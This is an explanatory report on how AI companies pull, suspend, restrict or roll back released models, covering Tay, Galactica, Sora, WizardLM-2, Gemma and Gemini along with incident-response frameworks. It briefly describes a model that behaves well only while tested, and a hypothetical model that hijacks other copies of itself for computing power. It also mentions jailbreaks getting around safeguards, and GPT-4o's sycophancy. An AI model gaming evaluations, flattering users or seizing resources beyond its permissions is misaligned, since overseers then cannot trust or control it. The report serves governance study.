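# Pulling or rolling back AI models and features after public release

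## What counts as pulling or rolling back a released AI system

A *reversal* is any step a company takes to withdraw some or all of what it made available in a public AI release. The company might switch off a chatbot, return users to an earlier version, block a kind of picture that an image generator used to make, or close a feature to children. A *trigger* is the event or pressure that leads the company to act, such as a run of offensive outputs on social media, a lawsuit, a government order or a backlash from paying customers.

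The practice of pulling released AI systems predates the current generation of chatbots. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and shut it down about 16 hours later, after it began posting racist messages. AI products have since become more complicated, and companies now have many ways to pull or roll back part of a product without shutting it all down.

### The parts of an AI product

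A chatbot or image generator has several separate parts that contribute to each answer. The core part is the *model*, a very large collection of numbers (its *weights*, or parameters) that training has adjusted until the model turns a request into plausible text or images. To change the model itself, the company has to train it further or swap in another set of weights.

The company adds instructions and checks around the model. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company places before every conversation. It can include what tone to take, what to refuse, and today's date. A *safety classifier* is a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests or outputs. It may check the user's message before it reaches the model, the answer before it reaches the user, or both. The company also adds ordinary product features, such as the app itself,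 photo uploads, an age check, and a feed where people share what they have made.

A company can take back one of these parts without changing the others. Suppose an image generator produces convincing pictures of a living actor in scenes that never happened. The company could retrain the model, add a line to the system prompt, set a classifier to block the actor's name and face, remove the upload button, or close the whole service. These options differ in cost, speed, and resistance to *jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should block.

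All of this assumes that the company still controls the model. A *hosted model* runs on the company's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to it. The company can change a hosted model or switch it off. *Open weights* are parameters that anyone may download, so copies survive even if the company withdraws the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how AI developers should respond to incidents after release, limits its scheme to hosted models because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open models.

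### Four kinds of reversal

A *withdrawal* is the removal of a model or feature with no stated plan to bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues cite the early case of Galactica, a language model for scientists that Meta removed three days after launching it in 2022.

A *suspension* is a removal that the company announces as temporary. Companies usually call this a "pause". Tay's removal began as a suspension. According to eWeek, a banner on Tay's home page included the words "going offline for a while".

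A *rollback* replaces a new version of an AI product or model with the earlier one. *The AI graveyard*, Forristal's running list of AI products that closed or disappointed, includes an example. In July 2026, OpenAI redesigned the ChatGPT app around several separate modes. Users found the result confusing, and the company soon brought back the familiar interface.

A *restriction* leaves the product available but blocks some uses, users or countries. In late 2025, Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats, as Forristal notes.

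Products that come back often do so through a *staged return*, in steps, for example to paying users first.

O'Brien and colleagues classify these measures differently. Their list runs from limits on particular users and on how often anyone may use the model, through limits on features (such as an output filter) and permitted uses, to shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats this range and describes it as a spectrum whose steps a developer can combine. Neither scheme lists rollback separately, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a company may have to pull earlier versions too if it cannot tell whether going back to one would solve the problem. For an ordinary product fault, however, a rollback is often the mildest remedy, since users keep something that works. But it requires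 an earlier version without the fault, which a brand-new product like Tay doesn't have.

### Delays before release and closures for business reasons

Postponing a product is not a reversal, because the public never had it. In 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that takes regular screenshots of a Windows PC so that the owner can search them later. Privacy and security critics objected at once, and Microsoft held the feature back for nearly a year, according to Forristal. Similar pressure is behind many reversals, but in this case no user lost anything, and Microsoft had to decide without any record of real use.

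Companies usually discontinue AI products for commercial reasons. Forristal's list includes Figgs AI, a role-play service whose developers could no longer afford to keep it free, and OpenAI's browser Atlas, whose best features moved into ChatGPT. The closure of Sora, OpenAI's video app, also belongs in this group, though less obviously.

OpenAI launched the Sora app alongside a new video model on 30 September 2025, according to its announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Users uploaded a short video of themselves and could then appear in generated scenes. The app passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) reports that the app filled with deepfakes of living and dead celebrities, and that after criticism OpenAI stopped letting users generate a celebrity's likeness or voice without express consent. This reversal was a restriction,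 because the app stayed open and OpenAI ended only one use of it.

Closing Sora was a separate decision, which OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026. A spokesperson cited the company's narrower focus and its growing demand for compute, the processing power that runs AI models. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The article *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported losses of roughly $1 million a day and said that daily users had dropped from a peak of about a million to less than half that. OpenAI had reportedly already moved Sora's processing capacity to a new model for coding and business products.

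The timetable also fits a business decision. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April, 33 days after the announcement, and the API was to run until 24 September, which gave developers six months' notice. A company that thought its video model was dangerous would be unlikely to keep selling it for that long or to offer it to another company. In October, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was in talks to let a film start-up use and customise Sora.

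The two decisions may be connected. MacRumors judged that the new limits reduced interest in the app, and if so, they helped bring on the closure. But MacRumors gives no figures, and the novelty wearing off would have caused the same decline. A rough test for such mixed cases is whether the company would have acted if nobody had complained or been harmed. It probably would not have limited celebrity videos, but it probably would still have closed the app, which was losing $1 million a day.

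### Five dates and four intervals

Accounts of reversals tend to give a single figure ("pulled within a day"), and the figures often measure different things. Five dates make the cases comparable:

- t0, the launch of the version or feature at fault
- t1, the first public report of the problem
- t2, the first restriction of the product
- t3, full removal of the model or feature
- t4, its return

Four intervals follow from them.

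| Interval | Formula | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detection | t1 − t0 | How long the problem went without public notice |
| Response time | t2 − t1 | How long the company took to act once the problem was public |
| Completion | t3 − t2 | How long the company took to get from a first limit to full removal |
| Absence | t4 − t2 | How long users went without some or all of what they had |

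Time to detection depends on *public* notice, so it does not show whether a company may have known of a fault weeks earlier from its own monitoring. Absence starts at t2, the first restriction, because users begin to lose something then, even if full removal comes later or never. In a staged return, t4 is the day the first group of users gets the product back.

Many cases lack one of the dates. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that raises the number of requests customers may send its model each hour (t0), long after the model's launch. Journalists then discover and report that political groups are using the model to run a campaign to destabilise a small country (t1). The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers (t2), and lifts it again several months later (t4). There is no t3 because the model was never taken offline. A withdrawal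 has no t4 because the model does not return.

### Tay, measured

Microsoft built Tay to chat like an American teenager and to learn from the people who talked to it. Some of them deliberately taught it to be abusive, and within hours it was praising Hitler and insulting women by name.

Tay's launch and shutdown are known to the minute because Twitter builds the time of posting into each tweet's identification number, and BetaNews linked to Tay's first greeting and its sign-off. The greeting was posted at 12:14 UTC on 23 March 2016 (t0) and the sign-off at 04:20 UTC on 24 March (t3), 16 hours and 6 minutes later. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline* also gave 16 hours. BetaNews reported more than 24 hours, which the tweets it linked to contradict.

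The dates in between are less certain. Fortune (2016) reproduced a complaint from the game developer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, that users had taken only hours to ruin the bot. Her post is dated 24 March, so others had probably noticed the problem before her. Know Your Meme, a catalogue of internet culture and a weak source for timings, reports that Microsoft deleted racist tweets and changed how the bot learned throughout the day. Deleting old tweets doesn't limit the product, but changing how the bot learned would count as a first restriction, and so as t2, though the hour is unknown.

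The total is still fixed, because the first three intervals add up to the time between launch and removal:

(t1 − t0) + (t2 − t1) + (t3 − t2) = t3 − t0 ≈ 16 hours

Microsoft's response time was under 16 hours, possibly far under, because the well-known 16-hour figure covers the product's entire time online. Comparing that figure with another company's response time would make Microsoft look slower than it was.

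Tay's reappearance on Twitter on 30 March 2016 does not count as a return, because a return is a decision to restore the product and Microsoft never made one. Snopes (2016) explains that Microsoft had switched the bot on by accident while working on it. *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) describes how it posted about smoking drugs in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop. Counting the accident as t4 would give an absence of six days. Microsoft had first spoken of "some adjustments", but by 25 March, according to the BBC's *Tay*, it had apologised and taken the bot off Twitter for the foreseeable future. The suspension had become a withdrawal, and in December 2016 Microsoft released a different chatbot, Zo.

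### Reversal as a form of restraint

An AI company shows restraint when it declines to offer something it could offer. The familiar form is holding a model back before release. Reversing a release is also restraint, because the company gives up a product that people are using and that it could have kept running. It may also damage its reputation and lose revenue and customers to competitors. OpenAI's closure of Sora, by contrast, was an ordinary business decision because the product was losing money.

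When a company pulls or rolls back an AI system, some of the harm may already have happened. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before it stopped, according to eWeek. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive ones, but Fortune found screenshots of them still circulating.

Releasing a model gives the company evidence about how it behaves in use. Before release, the company has only test results and predictions, and O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why these fall short. Testing methods are still new, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can check. Some dangers, such as hostile users or unexpected interactions with other systems, appear only after release, and some harms build up slowly. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Models also change after release, as developers update them and outsiders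 find ways to make them more capable.

Companies can rely on this argument too much. Fortune published criticism that it would not have been hard for Microsoft to give Tay a list of forbidden terms or moderate it by hand for a few days. Hostile users on Twitter were well known by 2016, so Microsoft did not need a public launch to learn about them.

Waiting also makes a reversal more disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Tay and Galactica were pulled so soon after launch that little else depended on them. Once other firms build a model into their own software, a shutdown can break that software, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. The researchers worry that companies will become less willing to pull a model as more of their customers rely on it.

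## How a release is reversed technically, and why open weights cannot be recalled

A company that hosts its own model can change a product within minutes, but the quick measures mostly work around a fault without removing it from the model. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, a guide for organisations that run AI products, therefore recommends acting in stages. In the first hour, the organisation blocks inputs known to cause harm, turns on filters or restricts access. Over the rest of the first day, it widens those blocks to cover similar requests. Repairing the classifier or the model comes last and can take days or weeks.

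### Six ways to reverse a hosted release

The quickest change is usually to the system prompt. The company rewrites a few lines of text, and the new instructions apply to later conversations without retraining. OpenAI did this late on a Sunday night in April 2025, after an update had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But the weights don't change, so the model may follow the new instructions only some of the time, and a jailbreak can get around them. The instructions can also make unrelated answers worse, because they precede every conversation.

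A filter works outside the model, and the simplest kind is a list of forbidden words or requests. Microsoft recommends such lists on its security blog as a first response but calls them "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt. A classifier is better at catching reworded requests, but the company has to collect examples, train the classifier on them and test it. A company that already has a classifier can act faster by changing the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a message.

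Lowering the classifier's threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Such over-blocking is hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. The model can still give a harmful answer to any request that gets through.

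Switching off a feature removes one thing that the product does, such as browsing the web or making pictures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the example of Google, which paused Gemini's images of people in February 2024. If engineers have built the feature with its own switch, turning it off can take minutes, and users can't restore it by rewording their prompts. The rest of the product keeps working as before, so a fault that also appears elsewhere in it will remain. Software that customers have built around the feature may break. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a company shortened the context window, the amount of text that a model can handle at once, requests longer than the new limit would stop working.

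A company can also leave the model unchanged and limit who may use it, by age, payment or country, though this makes the model no safer for the remaining users. O'Brien and colleagues cite OpenAI's blocking of users in Italy. Such limits are quick to impose if the company already knows the relevant fact about each user. It knows who pays, but it may know nothing about the people who use another firm's app built on its model. A child can also give a false age, and users can get around a national block with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country.

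Restoring earlier weights changes the model itself, so it removes a fault that an update introduced, but it is slower than editing a prompt. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. A popular model runs as many copies on many servers, and engineers have to replace them while requests keep arriving. A rollback also discards the update's improvements and restores the old version's faults. Customers who have adjusted their software to the new version may have to adjust it again. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that changing or shutting down a deployed model also makes it harder for researchers to reproduce earlier results.

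Removing the model from the API ends all use of it through the company. Removal can be quick, but every product built on the model stops working unless its developer has a substitute. Companies therefore give notice of ordinary retirements. OpenAI emails customers and lists the model on a public page beforehand, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running AI systems. An emergency leaves no time for such notice. Removal also cannot take back what users have already obtained from the model. O'Brien and colleagues write that if someone has circulated a design for a pathogen, containment of that incident has failed, though new restrictions may prevent another.

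### The framework of O'Brien, Ee and Williams

*Deployment corrections*, a paper by three researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts a procedure from cybersecurity for AI models that could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone start a pandemic. Under this procedure, a company can combine measures from five categories.

| Category | Examples |
| --- | --- |
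| Users | Block certain people or groups; admit only approved ones |
| Frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or applications |
| Capabilities or features | Filter outputs; stop customers from training the model further; retrain it to remove a dangerous ability |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications; cut the model off from outside tools |
| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market; power it off; destroy it; bar its return until an independent review |

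The right choice depends on the threat. A cap on requests slows a propaganda campaign that needs thousands of messages, but it does little against a person who needs one dangerous answer. An output filter works better in that case.

The procedure has four stages. Most of the work is in the first, preparation, when the company works out what could go wrong and sets thresholds for acting. In one example, the threshold is evidence that someone is using the model to design a new pathogen. Once it has that evidence, the company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation.

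Rolling back a model requires a stored earlier version that still works. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends keeping secure backups of models and regularly testing that they can be restored. It also recommends recording every version of the system prompt, so that investigators can tell which instructions were in force when a model gave a bad answer.

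Customers also need a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and they want contracts to require such backups where an interruption could hurt people. But a contract that guarantees minimum uptime could push a company to restore a dangerous model too soon, so the researchers recommend exceptions for emergencies.

Someone must also have the authority to act. In CoSAI's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and the legal team advises. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a hypothetical model that hijacks requests to other copies of itself to gain computing power. Customers start getting irrelevant answers between one and two in the morning. When they mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential users.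 By five o'clock the security team has concluded that a hack is under way, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader checks the written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them.

Automatic limits of this kind make sense when people would react too slowly. O'Brien and colleagues point to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. But false alarms can cause a model to be pulled for no reason, and staff who see too many stop taking alarms seriously. The researchers recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as a filter, and a high one for shutdown.

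The second stage, monitoring, supplies the evidence for these decisions. Microsoft warns that without it, a company may first hear of a problem from social media or customer complaints. Privacy protections make monitoring harder, because a company that keeps few records of conversations has less to investigate. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) adds that a company that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend the whole system when a narrower measure would be enough.

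In the third stage, execution, the company first contains the harm, perhaps by closing one account, and then repairs the cause. In the fourth, recovery, it tests the repaired model, ideally with outside help, before restoring service. One successful test is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Microsoft therefore advises watching the model closely for a period after each repair.

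O'Brien and colleagues support their framework with invented scenarios and analogies from other industries, so it describes options for a company but doesn't establish which work best. They acknowledge that planning cannot remove the competitive disadvantage of pulling a model.

Later work has filled in parts of the scheme. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* treats corrections after release as one of several overlapping defences. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* argues that O'Brien and colleagues dealt mainly with how companies should organise themselves, and that the technical side needs much more research. CoSAI's guidance supplies some technical detail, though mostly for attacks on AI systems. For example, it advises companies to disable a compromised AI agent's tools and to clear a compromised chatbot's memory.

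Practice seems to lag behind the plans. *Beyond Training* counts four vendors that partially offer documented ways to slow, suspend or retire access to a model. In *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked incident-response plans third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's policy that allows for rollback and, as a last resort, full removal from the market. The assessors objected that the policy does not specify what would trigger these steps, which thresholds are meant to do.

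### Why open weights are different

All six measures depend on control of the servers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded copy of an open model without contacting the company that made it. The company cannot edit that copy's system prompt, add a classifier or replace it with an earlier version. It can delete its own download page and publish a corrected model, but users decide whether to switch. A company loses control in the same way if someone steals the weights of a hosted model.

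Microsoft discovered this with WizardLM-2, a language model that researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published in April 2024. They had built it by further training Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Within hours, Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. The team apologised on 16 April in a post that Android Authority reproduced, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step before release, and was completing the test.

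Microsoft's rules required approval from its Deployment Safety Board, which checks whether a model can do harmful things such as produce violent content, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). Microsoft therefore took the model down because of a missed procedure, and the accounts of the takedown describe no harm to anyone.

The deletion came too late to contain the model. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to the same two sites. OctoAI, a company that hosted open models for customers, had put WizardLM-2 on its own servers and kept offering it after the withdrawal. It also published the model's results on the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had failed to run before release.

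The removal ended Microsoft's distribution of an untested model. People who wanted it then had to get a copy from someone else, with no assurance that it matched the original. That may have reduced the number of new users, but anyone determined to get the model still could.

### Gemma's removal from AI Studio

Google's removal of Gemma was narrower. Gemma is a family of open models, and Google also offered it through AI Studio, a website where developers can try models without setting them up themselves. In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, when asked whether she had been accused of rape, had invented an accusation and provided links to fake news articles.

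Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive on Friday, 31 October. Google announced late the same day that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, according to Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*. Google's response took longer than the hours between the letter and the announcement, because Blackburn had already questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about false claims that Gemma had made about her and the activist Robby Starbuck.

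Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use the company had never intended, according to Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that developers could still reach the model through the API. This report classes the change as a restriction because Google closed one route to the model and left the others open.

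In a second letter, which her office published as *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn argued that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, and that the removal did nothing to stop them. She said Gemma had reached more than 200 million people. That figure may count downloads rather than people, and one person or automated system can download a model many times.

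She was right that the removal did not contain the model. Downloaded copies were unchanged and could repeat the same false claims. But people with no programming skills could no longer ask Gemma questions in AI Studio, which was the use Google said it wanted to stop.

Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google could have prevented the fault, but one question cannot establish why Gemini did better. Google can run filters and other checks on Gemini on its own servers, but it cannot force people who run Gemma themselves to keep such checks in place. Her demand that Google shut its models down until it could control them was feasible for Gemini but not for copies of Gemma on other people's machines.

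### Limits on copies already in circulation

Other companies can sometimes act where the developer cannot. GitHub and Hugging Face can delete copies from their sites. O'Brien and colleagues also propose a role for cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, whose computers run most large AI services. A provider could trace a harmful service to the customer running it and shut it down, even if the model is open. This would not stop someone running a copy on a private machine, and monitoring customers more closely would raise privacy problems.

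The more dependable safeguard comes before the weights are public. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers of the most capable models to offer a hosted version first, and to release the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. Even a few days of hosting would have helped with WizardLM-2, because Microsoft noticed the missing test within hours and could have switched the model off. A trial period is less reliable in a case like Gemma's, because a false claim about one person may not surface until somebody asks about her, which could easily be after the trial ends.

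## Meta's Galactica demo and the criticism that ended it

In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a family of language models for science, publishing the weights and opening a public web demo. Within hours, people began posting false and offensive articles the demo had generated. Meta took the demo down two days later but left the weights public.

### A language model for science

Researchers publish far more than anyone can read. Search engines find documents, but people still have to write the reviews and encyclopedia articles that organise them. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Galactica* that a language model could write these texts, as well as suggest references, work through equations and describe proteins.

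The team trained five models, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. The training text totaled 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83% of it from 48 million scientific documents, mostly papers. Most of the rest was code, reference works and databases of chemicals and proteins. Other developers were training on huge amounts of text from the web, and Taylor and colleagues wanted to see whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would work better. They also put special markers around every reference in the training text so a user could ask for a citation at any point in a draft.

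### What the benchmarks measured

The largest model beat bigger general-purpose models on many tests, including GPT-3 from OpenAI, PaLM from Google and Meta's own OPT.

| Test | Task | Largest Galactica model | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equations | Write out a well-known equation, given its name | 68.2% | GPT-3: 49.0% |
| MATH | Solve mathematics problems | 20.4% | PaLM: 8.8% |
| PubMedQA | Answer questions about biomedical research | 77.6% | Previous best: 72.2% |
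| Citations in context | Name the paper that an author cited at a given point | 36.6% | Best search tool: 8.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Pick the true answer to a question | 26% | OPT: 21% |

Each of these tests requires a short answer that an examiner can mark as right or wrong. A user of the demo could ask for an encyclopedia article with dozens of claims, and no test measured how many of those claims would be true. Even if each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, an article with 20 claims has only a 36% chance (0.95^20) of containing no errors.

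One test did score free text, by measuring how much the wording of the model's description of a protein's function overlapped with a reference description. But a false sentence can share most of its words with a true one, so a high score didn't guarantee that the description was accurate.

Galactica was still unreliable, even though it beat other models. In the citation test, the largest model named the wrong paper nearly two-thirds of the time, although some of those may have been real papers that another author could reasonably have cited. The training text also included practice questions from PubMedQA, which contributed to Galactica's score on that test.

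Taylor and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They called the TruthfulQA results low in absolute terms. They also listed checking that outputs are factual as future work, describing it as "critical for production applications" of language models.

### From launch to takedown

Meta launched the Galactica demo on 15 November 2022. The company advertised that the model could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and generate Wiki articles, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The same day, a user of the forum MetaFilter opened the thread *Next Into the AI Woodchipper* (2022), where people shared examples of the output. One generated article compared deflector shields with proton torpedoes. Another described a pilot study that used hamsters to test lasers for destroying bridges.

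Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* describes two other Galactica outputs, a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass and an article on linguistic prejudice that claimed Black people have no language of their own.

Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked the demo about things he knew personally. He wrote that every answer was wrong or biased but sounded authoritative, according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. When he asked how to build a realistic 3D figure in clothing from a single image or video, the demo returned a nonexistent paper and code repository, both credited to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. It also gave him the abstract of a fictitious paper under the name of Thiemo Alldieck, who worked at Google.

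Meta took the demo down on 17 November. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* quotes the announcement, in which the team thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted more angrily, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

Sources disagree about whether Meta's Galactica demo lasted two days or three, but not about its dates. Meta released it on 15 November and withdrew it on 17 November, two days later, so it was online on three calendar days. The AI education company DeepLearning.AI published both figures. Its letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* says that Meta withdrew the demo two days after releasing it, while its year-end review, *Language models grew more reliable and less biased in 2022*, says that it lasted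 three days. The withdrawal date comes from an MIT Technology Review article of 18 November, reproduced in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, which says that the takedown happened "yesterday".

Meta took about two days to respond, compared with less than 16 hours for Microsoft's Tay. Meta's first restriction was also to remove the demo entirely. The demo was described as "paused", but Meta never brought it back, so in practice it was withdrawn.

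Meta withdrew the demo but not the models. In July 2026, Hugging Face's download page for the largest version, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, still offered the weights under a non-commercial licence and showed 701 downloads in the previous month. That version needs a specialised server, so most people who had tried the demo could not have run it at home. The smaller versions need much less computing power. As with Gemma, the takedown mainly stopped casual users.

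### Critics and defenders

Much of the criticism was about how Meta had presented the tool. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, said that Meta had promoted Galactica as a way to get facts, when it worked more like a game of finishing half-written sentences. Meta did warn on every output that it might be unreliable, and stated on the website that text could look authentic and still be wrong. But the same warning on every output does not help readers find the false sentences. Readers normally take scientific prose, equations and references as signs that somebody has done the research, and Galactica could produce all of these without any research behind them.

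Black worried that researchers would be cited for papers they had never written, and that real papers would then cite the fakes. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said the false but fluent output was entirely predictable.

LeCun blamed misuse. Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, made a similar point a year later, saying that journalists had asked the demo about subjects outside its domain (quoted in Willison, 2023). Bouchard, who writes about AI research, thought the drama was excessive and wanted the model online so people could test its limits and improve it. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Lambert called the backlash overblown and noted that it came before developers had clear norms for language model demos.

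The misuse defence fits the crushed-glass study, since nobody seriously asks for such a thing, but it doesn't fit Black's tests. He asked about published research in his own field, which is what Meta had built Galactica for.

The defenders had a stronger case about harm. Accounts of the episode do not identify anyone who was harmed or any fake paper that entered the scientific literature. But the damage Black described would have taken months or years to appear, so a two-day demo is weak evidence for either side. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined that the system had worthwhile uses despite its flaws, but thought Meta should have studied users first and been frank about the undesirable uses.

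In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, published in AI and Society, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) use the model's technical design to explain the gap between Meta's promotion and the "abysmal outputs". They also argue that language models are poor at abduction, which is forming a new hypothesis to explain observations. If they are right, a model like Galactica might summarise science but could not automate the invention of theories.

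Their last argument would apply even if everything Galactica wrote were true. Scientists sometimes discover things they were not looking for, and a system that selects what they see could make such discoveries rarer. Galactica's test results partly support this worry. Taylor and colleagues found that the smaller models were biased towards already popular papers, and that the largest still was to some degree. Taylor told Lambert that the team had worried about a "rich get richer" effect, in which the most cited papers gain even more citations.

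### What the developers said later

In a 2023 statement, Taylor conceded that his team had released a *base model* "without checks". A base model has learned to continue text but has had no further training in how to respond to users. The team had eight people, far fewer than other language model teams at the time, and Taylor said they had lost "situational awareness" at the launch because they were overworked.

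The demo had a content filter, but it was the wrong kind of check for this problem. Computing reports that the demo refused to write about racism or AIDS. The filter therefore blocked legitimate questions about AIDS, yet it allowed an article on eating glass. Taylor told Lambert that the filter itself caused a backlash.

He also said that raising the model's *temperature*, which controls how often it picks a less likely next word, had made the citations worse. The team had raised it to 0.7 for the demo because the prose read better that way. This may explain some of the invented papers, but it can't explain all of the errors, given how often the model named the wrong paper in the team's own tests.

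Accounts conflict on what Galactica was for. During the controversy, a Meta spokesperson called it exploratory research with "no product plans". Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat in 2023 that nobody was supposed to write papers with it. But Taylor told Lambert that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers, to provide a "co-pilot for writing papers". Both accounts could be true if the agreement was an early plan that never reached Meta's product divisions. Still, the agreement suggests that users who expected a writing tool had understood the developers' intentions fairly well.

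The explanations for the takedown differ too:

- LeCun said that the team was distraught at the vitriol on Twitter.
- Pineau said that Meta wanted to make sure people "were not misled into using it", and that it had released the model without a guide to responsible use.
- Taylor hinted to Lambert at undisclosed reasons that would astonish people, and said he wasn't sure he could discuss them.

LeCun gave a reason about the staff and Pineau gave one about the users, but both described a response to what happened in public after the launch. Neither mentioned a specific injury. Taylor's hint can't be checked, but it is a reason not to assume the public explanations are complete.

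### ChatGPT, two weeks later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 13 days after Meta took down the Galactica demo. Users soon found that ChatGPT, like Galactica, gave confident, plausible answers that were false. OpenAI had acknowledged this problem in its launch announcement and called it "challenging" to fix. ChatGPT stayed online and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

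A tendency to state falsehoods fluently therefore cannot by itself explain why Meta pulled its system while OpenAI kept its own running. Neither can disclaimers, because both companies gave them.

Meta offered Galactica as a new way to get scientific knowledge, so a false answer was a failure at its main purpose. ChatGPT was a general chatbot, and people could enjoy it for tasks where accuracy mattered less, such as writing a poem. Galactica could write poems too, but Lambert recalled that this worked only if the user formatted the request like a document heading.

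Galactica and ChatGPT also had different audiences. Galactica attracted scientists, who could spot errors in their own fields and whose names might appear on fake papers. Most of ChatGPT's users had less reason to check its answers and less to lose from a mistake, so its errors may have been noticed less often even if they were just as serious.

Taylor gave two further reasons. He thought the chat format was a large part of ChatGPT's success and that people distrusted Meta, partly because they still associated it with the 2016 US election. In his view, the breakthrough was always going to come from a company with "less reputational baggage".

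The models also differed technically, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further, using human rankings of its answers, to reduce untruthful, biased or harmful output. Taylor doubted that similar training would have saved Galactica. Pineau said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, but she gave no figures, and the Galactica paper came out too early to include ChatGPT in its comparisons. The two launches differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much framing and audience contributed, though it makes them plausible causes.

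Meta was more careful with its next major language model, Llama, which it released in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. When someone asked why, LeCun replied that Meta had made its last model available to everyone and that people "threw vitriol at our face". A week after the release, someone posted a download link for Llama's weights on the forum 4chan.

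## Gemini's images of people, from suspension to staged return

Meta never brought back the Galactica demo, but Google did restore its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people. Google suspended the feature in February 2024, then returned it to paying users after six months and to free users after about a year.

### Why Google tuned Gemini for variety

Image models learn from captioned pictures and reproduce the patterns in them. A request for "a doctor" doesn't specify sex or ethnicity, and a model tends to draw the same kind of person each time. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which models drew doctors as men and nurses as women. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) reports that critics had also faulted image tools from companies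 like OpenAI for showing mostly white people in professional jobs and Black people in stereotypical roles.

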